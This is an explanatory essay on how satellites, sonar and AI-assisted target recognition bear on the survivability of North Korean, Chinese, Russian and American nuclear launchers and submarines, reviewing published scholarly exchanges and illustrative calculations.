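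Even with a road in full view, an observer may not find a launcher, which could be in a tunnel or look like any other truck. Lieber and Press say that radar satellites can show that a moving vehicle is the size of a truck, and that this may be enough to justify an attack if North Korea has already used nuclear weapons and the vehicle is near a missile garrison. They expect a commander to demand more certainty before using a nuclear weapon than a conventional one.

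Suppose, for illustration, that an attacker had an independent 97 percent chance of finding each of 50 launchers. The chance of finding all 50 would be 0.97⁵⁰, or about 22 percent, and on average 1.5 would escape. Crews would also look for the 3 percent of the road network that nobody can see, rather than spread themselves evenly over it.

The model shows that moving has become dangerous for North Korean launchers, but it does not estimate how many would survive. Lieber and Press also warn against applying the results to Russia or China, which are larger and have different terrain, more weapons and better defences.

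### Would countermeasures work?

Lieber and Press expect states that hide their nuclear forces to respond with jammers, decoys, anti-satellite weapons and carefully timed movements, but they give three reasons why those forces will still be more exposed than before.

First, hunters start with an advantage. They are usually richer, and skill with sensors also helps a country hide its own forces. Many countermeasures also create new problems. For example, a launcher that stays off the radio is harder to locate but easier to cut off from its commanders. Second, the hider has to defeat many kinds of sensor at once, including some it may not know about. Third, some weaknesses take a very long time to fix. China first built a missile submarine decades ago, and in 2017 experts still thought it would need decades more to make one quiet enough to survive.

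In their 2018 letter, Carr and MacDonald objected that this part of the argument listed only trends that favoured the seekers. They argued that hiders would get better technology as well, and that networks of sensors might become more vulnerable to electronic warfare. Without a comparison of the two sides, they saw no reason to assume that the seekers would gain the edge. Lieber and Press replied that launcher crews deep inside their own country once faced few kinds of surveillance, but now have to avoid satellites, ground sensors and much else. This is a good argument that hiding has become harder, but it doesn't answer Carr and MacDonald's question of whether seekers will gain the edge over hiders.

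In *Hide and Seek*, his 2021 MIT doctoral thesis, MacDonald made part of the missing comparison. He designed several constellations of radar satellites and used Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation many times with random variations, to estimate how well they would detect mobile launchers. He then modelled the attacker's uncertainty about each launcher's location and worked out how to cover the possible area with warheads. Finally, he simulated attacks on an equal opponent and a weaker one to see how many satellites the attacker needed.

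He found that following a launcher well enough to attack it would take 50 or more radar satellites, at a total cost of a few hundred billion dollars. He also found that cheap or already available countermeasures could defeat them, and concluded that radar satellites were unlikely to undermine mobile missiles. His number is far higher than Lieber and Press's 20 because they had calculated only how often a satellite could see the roads.

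Lieber and Press could answer that they never relied on satellites alone. MacDonald (2023) addressed this in *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space*, a talk at Stanford that considered several kinds of sensor working together. He argued that other scholars had implicitly assumed crews would operate their missiles badly, and he concluded that simple changes in how crews operate are enough to keep the missiles safe today. His model this time was qualitative, so it gives no survival rate. If he is right, survival depends less on what sensors can do than on how well a country trains and runs its missile force, and North Korea and China may differ a great deal in this.

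### Hunting China's launchers

*The Limits of Damage Limitation* (2017), an exchange of letters in *International Security*, follows the contest between hiders and seekers through several more moves. Charles Glaser and the physicist Steve Fetter had argued in 2016 that the United States should not try to keep an ability to limit the damage China could do in a nuclear war. Brendan Green and Austin Long accused them of the "fallacy of the last move", which means listing China's countermeasures without considering how the United States would respond.

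Green and Long had a response to most of these countermeasures. Radar could direct more specialised sensors to tell decoys from real launchers. Mountain roads are few and steep, so a launcher hiding in the mountains would move slowly along predictable routes. A jammer would show the Americans which area China was trying to protect. They also doubted that Chinese crews could go long without communicating, because the crews travel with support vehicles and have to arrange fuel, halts and rest.

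Glaser and Fetter replied that jammers are cheap enough for China to buy hundreds for every missile. China could also put an identical jammer on each missile, so that its launchers looked like decoys. The United States would then face tens of thousands of possible targets.

They also calculated what would happen if China moved its launchers to the Gobi Desert, where a suitable vehicle could drive in any direction at up to 65 kilometres an hour. An American missile takes about 30 minutes to arrive, by which time a launcher could be anywhere within 32.5 kilometres of where the Americans last saw it, an area of about 3,300 square kilometres. The entire American missile force, with 1,490 warheads, could cover 25,000 to 60,000 square kilometres, depending on how much blast the launchers could withstand. That is enough to destroy only 8 to 20 launchers.

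The result depends heavily on time, because the area a launcher could be in grows with the square of the time it has to move. If every warhead arrived in 15 minutes, the same force could destroy roughly 30 to 80 launchers. Missiles fired from submarines at close range might arrive that quickly, but land-based missiles in the United States could not. An attacker could avoid the problem by tracking each launcher continuously and sending its new position to a warhead in flight. Glaser and Fetter point out that China could then jam the signal, or perhaps divert the warhead, and that fear of such interference has kept the United States from building missiles that accept instructions after launch.

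The Gobi calculation is convincing against a barrage by long-range missiles, but it applies less to a drone or aircraft already close enough to attack what it sees. Glaser and Fetter answer that aircraft would need hours to reach sites deep inside China, and that detecting even one would give crews time to move into shelters. If all else failed, China could launch its missiles on warning of an attack, or authorise commanders to fire without orders from Beijing. Both would raise the risk of accidental or unauthorised nuclear war. Green and Long thought Beijing would resist such steps, because authoritarian governments worry about losing control of their weapons.

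### Is damage limitation worth pursuing?

Green and Long treat a nuclear crisis as a contest over who will run more risk. A country that would survive an all-out war, however battered, can run more risk than one that would not. On this view, even an imperfect damage-limiting force helps the United States if China believes that an American president might gamble on it. Green and Long also doubt that restraint would reassure Beijing, because the United States will buy many of the same sensors for conventional war anyway. In a separate letter, Matthew Kroenig adds that any president would want to save as many Americans as possible.

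Glaser and Fetter accept the logic but think the benefit is small if the United States would still suffer terrible damage. They argue that saving people matters less if the survivors face famine and disease in a ruined country. They weigh this benefit against a cost that might reach hundreds of billions of dollars a decade and a higher chance of war, since China might use its weapons early for fear of losing them.

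Green and Long call this last point a contradiction. They ask why fear of losing its weapons would push China into a limited nuclear attack if American threats already deter it from one. Glaser and Fetter reply that the threats would probably deter China, but not always, and that China would feel the pressure in a war over something it valued enough to take the risk.

Glaser and Fetter say the two sides disagree less about the logic than about how strongly a damage-limiting force would deter China and influence its decisions, which is hard to estimate. Like Lieber and Press in their 2023 brief, Glaser and Fetter see value in damage limitation against small arsenals, where an attack might leave little or nothing to retaliate with. China has moved further from that category since 2017 by building new silos and expanding its force.

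### Cheaper satellites

Radar satellites have become much cheaper since these arguments began. Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, compare new radar satellites with a system that the Congressional Budget Office studied in 2007. That system's 21 large satellites would have cost $33–46 billion to design and build and about as much again to operate for 20 years. On the most optimistic assumptions, they could have watched fast-moving targets only 40 to 67 percent of the time. By 2024 the Finnish company ICEYE had launched 18 radar satellites at $5–10 million each, and at least four other companies were planning constellations.

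Each of these small satellites can survey only about a hundredth of the area that one of the 2007 designs could, so matching the 21 large ones would take about 2,100, costing roughly $10–20 billion before launch and operation. That saves much less than the price of one satellite suggests, but spreading the same capacity over thousands of satellites would leave far shorter gaps in coverage. Fetter and Sankaran think hundreds or thousands could provide persistent coverage. A large constellation is also harder to shoot down, which weakens one of the hider's main countermeasures.

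Optical satellites are less of a threat because they need daylight and fairly clear skies, conditions that occur over land about 30 percent of the time. Fetter and Sankaran checked a year of weather at two American submarine bases and two bomber bases and found that all four were visible at once less than 1 percent of the time.

MacDonald's cost estimate may therefore not hold for long, but his point about cheap countermeasures does not depend on the price of satellites. In the 1980s the Soviet Union worked on a mobile missile that would travel in a vehicle disguised as an ordinary articulated lorry. Fetter and Sankaran say that nobody could have distinguished it from the hundreds of thousands of real lorries, even with the best satellite images. They add that a country may not rehearse all its countermeasures in peacetime, so an attacker could not be sure that its methods would work in a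 real attack.

Persistent surveillance could be dangerous even if nobody can track launchers once they disperse. An attacker who saw crews preparing to leave their bases might strike before they left.

In the fighting of 2025 and 2026, Iran's opponents hunted its missile launchers from the air with conventional weapons. Such a campaign involves the same kind of search as a disarming strike, but it can succeed gradually. The attackers can return day after day, and a launcher that fires gives away its position. Each launcher they destroy reduces the number of missiles that arrive later. In a disarming strike, a single launcher that survives long enough to fire may destroy a city. A nuclear attacker does have the advantage that a large warhead can destroy a launcher whose position is known only roughly.

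### Submarines

Lieber and Press's best evidence that a hidden force can suddenly become exposed comes from the Cold War at sea. From the 1950s, the United States built a network of underwater microphones, connected by cable to computers on shore that picked out the faint sound of submarines. Aircraft and attack submarines then searched for the submarines the network had detected. In the late 1960s and 1970s, new American attack submarines with better sonar and more computing power became able to follow Soviet missile submarines from port to sea and back.

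Moscow learned of the problem in the late 1960s and took more than a decade to develop good countermeasures. It built quieter submarines, and missiles that could reach the United States from "bastions", defended waters near the Soviet coast. These measures seem to have greatly reduced the American advantage, though Lieber and Press call that judgement tentative because many records are still secret. The history supports their claim that concealment can "fail deadly", but it also shows that a state with enough money and time can recover.

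Saperstein objected in 2018 that, given the known laws of physics, nothing Lieber and Press described threatened America's missile submarines. They answered that the submarines the United States is now building will have to evade every sensor that Russia and China develop over the next 30 to 40 years. That is a reason for caution, but it does not show that a sensor able to find these submarines is possible.

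Ryan Snyder and Benoît Pelopidas made the objection more precise in *New Era or New Error?* (2019), a published exchange with Lieber and Press. They argued that Lieber and Press simply assumed that better listening and computing would again help those hunting submarines, as in the Cold War. The quantity to estimate is the greatest distance at which an enemy could hear an American missile submarine, which depends on how much noise the submarine makes. The actual noise level is secret, but Snyder and Pelopidas cite a 1980s estimate of 90 to 110 decibels for the Ohio class, which still carries America's submarine missiles.

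That 20-decibel range is a hundredfold difference in sound power. If sound spread evenly in all directions, an enemy could hear a submarine at the louder figure from ten times as far, over a hundred times the area. The detection distance determines whether a search is practical. To cover 10 million square kilometres of ocean, an enemy would need about 32,000 sensors if each could hear a submarine 10 kilometres away, and more than three million if each could hear only one kilometre. Following a submarine from port takes far fewer sensors, but the pursuer has to stay within hearing range for weeks without being heard.

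More recent work suggests that the distance at which submarines can be detected is shrinking. Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, reports that submarines are becoming harder to hear despite better sonar, and that nuclear submarines are already so quiet that they occasionally collide. Better processing cannot fully make up for this, because a system set to catch fainter sounds also raises more false alarms. Warmer seas may also help submarines hide. In simulations reported in *Climate Change and Military Power* (2024), detection ranges shrank in most of the areas studied in the North Atlantic and western Pacific.

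Submarine hunters could use active sonar, which sends out pulses of sound and detects their echoes, or look for signs other than sound. Radar satellites can in principle detect the waves that a shallow, fast submarine makes on the surface. But those waves are only 10 to 20 centimetres high, and Fetter and Sankaran say the satellite's operators would already have to know where to look. A submarine moving at 5 knots at a depth of 100 metres makes no detectable waves.

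Researchers still disagree about the longer term. In the 2020 Australian National University study *Transparent Oceans?*, Bradbury, Bainbridge and colleagues warned that the task of countering new ways to detect submarines "may be insuperable". Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, examined quantum sensors, satellites, advanced acoustics and AI, and found that only AI applied to passive sonar would improve detection, and only gradually. He thinks it highly unlikely that a threat to missile submarines will emerge in the coming decades.

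Russian and Chinese submarines are easier to detect than American ones, and they have to leave from ports close to American allies. Both countries therefore keep them near home and protect them with aircraft, ships and attack submarines. Stefanick expects new technology to help this defence more than it helps forces hunting the submarines, because sensors and underwater drones are easier to install and maintain in nearby waters than in distant ones. The United States also has fewer attack submarines to send into those waters (50 in 2022, down from 96 in 1985), and it would need them for many other jobs in a long war.

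## What AI adds to the hunt, and to hiding

Lieber and Press (2017) say very little about AI, and none of their calculations depends on it. They name it as a product of the computer revolution and otherwise mention only some related methods, such as radar data processing, "big data" searches for faint traces of submarines, and undersea drones that could shadow a submarine for months.

By 2023 Press gave AI a larger role. He revised the list of trends in remote sensing, dropping transmission speed as a separate item and adding computer processing power, which he called perhaps the most important trend. He writes that AI already helps sort raw intelligence and pick out hidden or moving targets from background noise, though he does not describe any particular system that does this. He expects AI to improve as developers train it on more data about how submarines and launchers appear to sensors.

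AI could help recognise launchers in sensor data, a step that the North Korean model left out. In *Artificial Intelligence, the Final Piece to the Counterforce Puzzle?*, a paper for Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, Loss (2019) points out that the growing number of sensors could quickly overwhelm the analysts who do this work.

### From pictures to targets

Hunting mobile missile launchers can fail badly, as it did in the 1991 Gulf War. Over 43 days, coalition aircraft carried out about 1,500 strikes against Iraq's mobile Scud launchers. Aircrews reported destroying about 80 launchers, and special forces claimed about 20 more. An official survey quoted by Loss could not confirm that aircraft had destroyed even one. Most of the targets the aircraft hit appear to have been decoys, tanker trucks and other objects that resembled launchers.

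AI could help at several stages of such a hunt, starting with sorting images. Project Maven, which the Pentagon launched in 2017, used algorithms to go through drone video from Iraq and Syria because analysts had more footage than they could handle. Software could also combine data from different sensors. A faint sound in the ocean that may mean nothing alone could be worth investigating if a magnetic sensor detects a steel hull nearby.

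A third use is learning an opponent's habits. To hunt Soviet submarines, Press says, American forces first studied their patrol areas, routes and communications in peacetime, then practised following them. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, 15 intelligence agencies and military commands worked together to map the roads and hiding places that Scud launchers might use, though no Scuds appeared and the plan was never tested. Software could keep such a map up to date. It could also choose which sensor to send next, which matters when a drone has only minutes to reach a suspicious vehicle before it enters a tunnel.

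Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green stated this idea early and cautiously in *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019). They wrote that machine learning could "in principle" help states find and track launchers and submarines, but that a disarming strike needs this information in real time.

### False alarms and missed launchers

Launchers are rare, so even a very accurate classifier can produce mostly false alarms. In a hypothetical case with 50 launchers among 10,000 vehicles, suppose a classifier correctly flags 99 percent of the launchers and wrongly flags 1 percent of the other vehicles. On average, it would flag 49.5 launchers and about 100 other vehicles, so about two thirds of its alarms would be false.

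A second sensor with the same error rates can help the attacker, who can then act only when both sensors flag a vehicle, or whenever either one does. The table assumes that errors are independent between the two sensors and across launchers.

| Rule | False alarms | Average launchers missed | Chance of finding all 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | about 100 | 0.5 | 61% |
| Two sensors, both must flag | about 1 | 1 | 37% |
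| Two sensors, either may flag | about 198 | 0.005 | 99.5% |

Requiring agreement almost eliminates false alarms, but it makes a complete disarming strike less likely. An attacker who fears retaliation would rather hit 198 vehicles that aren't launchers than miss one launcher. Hitting those vehicles with conventional weapons would be wasteful and kill civilians, and using nuclear weapons would mean 198 extra nuclear explosions.

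Real sensors also tend to make the same mistakes. The tanker trucks in Iraq looked like launchers on both infrared and radar. If 30 percent of the vehicles that fool the first sensor also fool the second, requiring both sensors to agree leaves about 30 false alarms instead of one. Shared blind spots weaken the other rule more, because it relies on one sensor finding what the other misses. If the second sensor also misses half the launchers that the first one misses, perhaps because they are in tunnels, the chance of finding all 50 falls from 99.5 to 78 percent.

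Knowing an opponent's habits improves the odds by shrinking the search. If analysts can rule out all but 1,000 of the vehicles without excluding any launchers, one sensor produces about 10 false alarms instead of 100. But a crew that changes its habits in wartime may be in a vehicle they ruled out.

False alarms are a much bigger problem in a large country. Fetter and Sankaran say that even a false-alarm rate of 0.01 percent could produce about 100 false targets for every real one. That implies about a million other vehicles per launcher, compared with 199 in the example above.

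The rarity of launchers also makes such a classifier hard to train. Loss notes that developers have few pictures of launchers and many of other vehicles, so a program can score well by hardly ever identifying a launcher. In the example, a program that never flagged anything would classify 99.5 percent of the vehicles correctly, while the useful classifier gets only 99 percent right. Developers can add artificial pictures of launchers, but the program may then mistake ordinary vehicles for launchers.

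### Using AI to hide

Fetter and Sankaran think that a technically advanced country could learn to fool these programs. Changes to an image that are too small for a person to notice can make a neural network misidentify it. The same altered image often fools networks that other people built separately, so a country could develop its tricks on its own software without seeing its rival's. In 2020 researchers defeated 13 recently proposed defences against such attacks, though nobody has found an attack that always works. Disguising a launcher is also harder than altering a digital image, because the disguise has to work from many angles and against several kinds of sensor.

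Simpler methods may be enough to fool a recognition program. Loss suggests building shells that make other vehicles look like launchers, or changing the appearance of real launchers during an alert so that they no longer match the training images. A U.S. Air Force experiment showed how fragile recognition can be. The developers had trained a program on sensor data showing a single missile at an angle. When they tested it on several missiles seen from almost directly above, it was right about 25 percent of the time, although its own estimate of its accuracy was 90 percent.

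Developers can correct such failures once they know about them. In 1991 the American Patriot missile defence system could not cope with Iraqi missiles that broke up in flight, and it needed 11 software changes to work. Fetter and Sankaran point out that a nuclear attacker would not have time to make such corrections.

Press refers readers to Edward Geist's book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023), which argues that AI helps with deception as well as detection. For example, a country could use its own recognition software to test decoys before deploying them. Press replies that even sceptics like Geist concede that operators of nuclear forces will become less confident that their forces can survive.

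The reply is a substantial concession, because the 2017 article argued that the weapons themselves were becoming more vulnerable, and a country can lose confidence in its forces without that happening. Deception should make the attacker less confident too. But the attacker needs to be almost certain before striking, while the defender needs only some doubt to start worrying. An AI system could therefore be too unreliable to support a disarming strike and still good enough to alarm the country it is watching.

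### What the public evidence supports

There is good public evidence that the United States wants to use AI to find missiles. In 2018 Reuters reported on a secret Pentagon programme to search satellite images and other data for signs that North Korea or another country was preparing to launch a nuclear missile. Project Maven and later military experiments used AI for related jobs, such as finding targets in video and warning of troops gathering at a border. Fetter and Sankaran describe all of these projects, but none of the projects shows that AI can track a country's launchers or submarines well enough for an attacker to destroy them.

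This lack of evidence is only weakly reassuring. Outside experts considered missile submarines practically invulnerable even while the American navy was secretly trailing Soviet ones. A government that had made a similar breakthrough with AI would have good reason to keep it secret.

The alternative is to infer what AI can do from its progress in other fields, which makes some of the older sceptical arguments now look weaker. In 2019 Loss argued that AI systems mostly could not transfer what they had learned to very different problems, but today's general-purpose models do many things that nobody specifically trained them to do. Fetter and Sankaran cited a 2020 warning that progress in deep learning was becoming unsustainable because it needed so much computing power. Progress has remained rapid since then.

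Other obstacles have less to do with the quality of the software. An attacker may have very few pictures of launchers on a wartime footing, and cannot fully test a system without fighting the war. The opponent will also try to defeat the system. Tracking real patrols in peacetime gives the attacker some practice, but crews may behave differently once they expect an attack.

### When fear of a disarming strike is enough

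A government can count a rival's satellites and estimate the accuracy of the rival's missiles, but it cannot easily tell how well the rival's software works, and that software may improve without any visible change in the forces that use it. Loss expects governments to assume the worst, as they have done before. The United States keeps its land-based missiles partly in case its submarines become vulnerable, and Russia and China object to American missile defences mainly because of what those defences might become.

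Loss writes that North Korea could disperse its launchers sooner, keep them on high alert and store warheads with their missiles. It could also let local commanders fire without orders from the capital, or plan to use nuclear weapons early in a war, before it lost them. These steps make a disarming strike harder, but they make an accidental or unauthorised launch more likely. If North Korea also built more missiles, the United States might expand the forces it uses to hunt them, and China could then start to worry about its own missiles.

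Horowitz and colleagues add that the countries most afraid of losing their deterrent will be the most willing to accept risky automation, such as nuclear-armed drones or other uncrewed vehicles that could get out of control or be hacked. Fear of a disarming strike could also influence the separate question of whether governments should use AI in decisions to launch nuclear weapons.

Fear can lead to sensible choices, as when Moscow built quieter submarines and moved its patrols to safer areas, but that response was slow and expensive. More dangerous choices, such as raising alert levels and delegating launch authority, are quick and cheap. The greatest danger therefore probably comes from poor countries with small arsenals, whose forces are also the easiest to destroy.

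Loss concludes that the world has probably entered a new era of counterforce, as Lieber and Press claimed, but that perceptions of threat are driving the instability more than AI itself. Nobody has shown, however, how much of any country's nuclear build-up responds to AI rather than to better missiles, missile defences or ordinary political rivalry, which weakens this argument.

### Missile defence as the last step

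A disarming strike can succeed without destroying every missile if the attacker can shoot down the rest. Press argues that defences could soon "mop up" the few weapons that survive. New American naval radars use a better semiconductor that makes them about 35 times more sensitive, so a few ships could defend an area the size of the United States. The radars' longer range also gives the ships time to fire, see whether the first interceptor worked, and fire again.

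A hypothetical example shows why combining a first strike with missile defense matters. A country has 100 single-warhead missiles, and its opponent has interceptors that succeed 70 percent of the time. If the opponent can take two independent shots at each missile, it stops 91 percent of them, so about nine of the 100 get through. If a first strike destroys 95 of the missiles beforehand, the opponent has a 62 percent chance of stopping all five that remain, but still a 38 percent chance of losing at least one city.

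These numbers favour the defence because they ignore decoys, multiple warheads and attacks on the radars. A country can also choose weapons that avoid the interceptors. According to Fetter and Sankaran, the American systems that defend large areas cannot hit anything below about 100 kilometres, because heat would blind the interceptors' infrared sensors. Hypersonic gliders fly below that, at 40 to 50 kilometres. Fetter and Sankaran conclude that gliders should make deterrence more stable by giving countries more confidence that they can retaliate.

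The improvements Press describes come mainly from radar hardware. AI might help defenders distinguish warheads from decoys or design better interceptors, but that is an inference from progress elsewhere. Fear of missile defence could already make a crisis worse. Loss expects this fear to push North Korea towards launching many missiles at once, early in a war, in the hope that at least one gets through.

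### Advanced AI and a decisive lead

A newer debate is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match the most competent humans at every kind of intellectual work. Some people want their country to build it first because they expect it to bring overwhelming military power. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that a race would be in nobody's interest, and they list nuclear instability among its dangers. They write that AI could help one side locate the other's warheads, missiles and submarines, that autonomous weapons could destroy command systems very quickly, and that even the impression of such an ability might undermine deterrence. A race would also leave less time to negotiate limits or calm a crisis.

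They also warn of preventive war. A government that believes a rival's AI will soon make its own nuclear weapons useless has a reason to attack while those weapons still work. This is an extreme version of Lieber and Press's argument about the fear of future vulnerability. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, likewise argues that a large lead in AI could end the restraint that mutual assured destruction has placed on the great powers.

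The size of the lead needed is uncertain. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum themselves doubt that a slight lead would be enough, and they think a big one would be hard to keep because rivals could steal the most advanced models or sabotage the project. If they are right, an AI race is less likely to end in a successful disarming strike than supporters or critics of the race suppose, though it could still frighten the side that was behind.

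Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace expect deterrence to survive. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, they discussed three ways AI might undermine it: by finding every weapon, by disabling the command networks, or by making missile defence much better. They think an attacker would have to succeed almost perfectly against an opponent that kept adapting. A single missile submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads. Lalwani asked whether a president would believe an AI system that claimed to know, with complete certainty, where all of China's nuclear weapons were.

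A president considering an attack out of the blue would probably not accept much uncertainty, but one who thought that nuclear war was about to start anyway might settle for much less than certainty. Despite his doubts about the technology, Loss says AI might offer a "good enough" way to limit the damage. Leaders may also trust a computer too much. The Arms Control Association, in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), warns that people under stress tend to accept a machine's analysis over their own judgement, even though AI systems often sound confident when they are wrong. The Air Force program that reported 90 percent success is a small example of such misplaced confidence.

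Lalwani and Winter-Levy allow for one major exception, that AI might start to improve too fast for other countries to respond. Even then, software could not by itself put thousands of radar satellites into orbit or spread millions of sensors across the oceans, and other countries would see much of that construction. A sudden breakthrough is more plausible in analysing data from existing sensors. A country could respond to that quickly with decoys and jamming, but only if it realised that it had become vulnerable.
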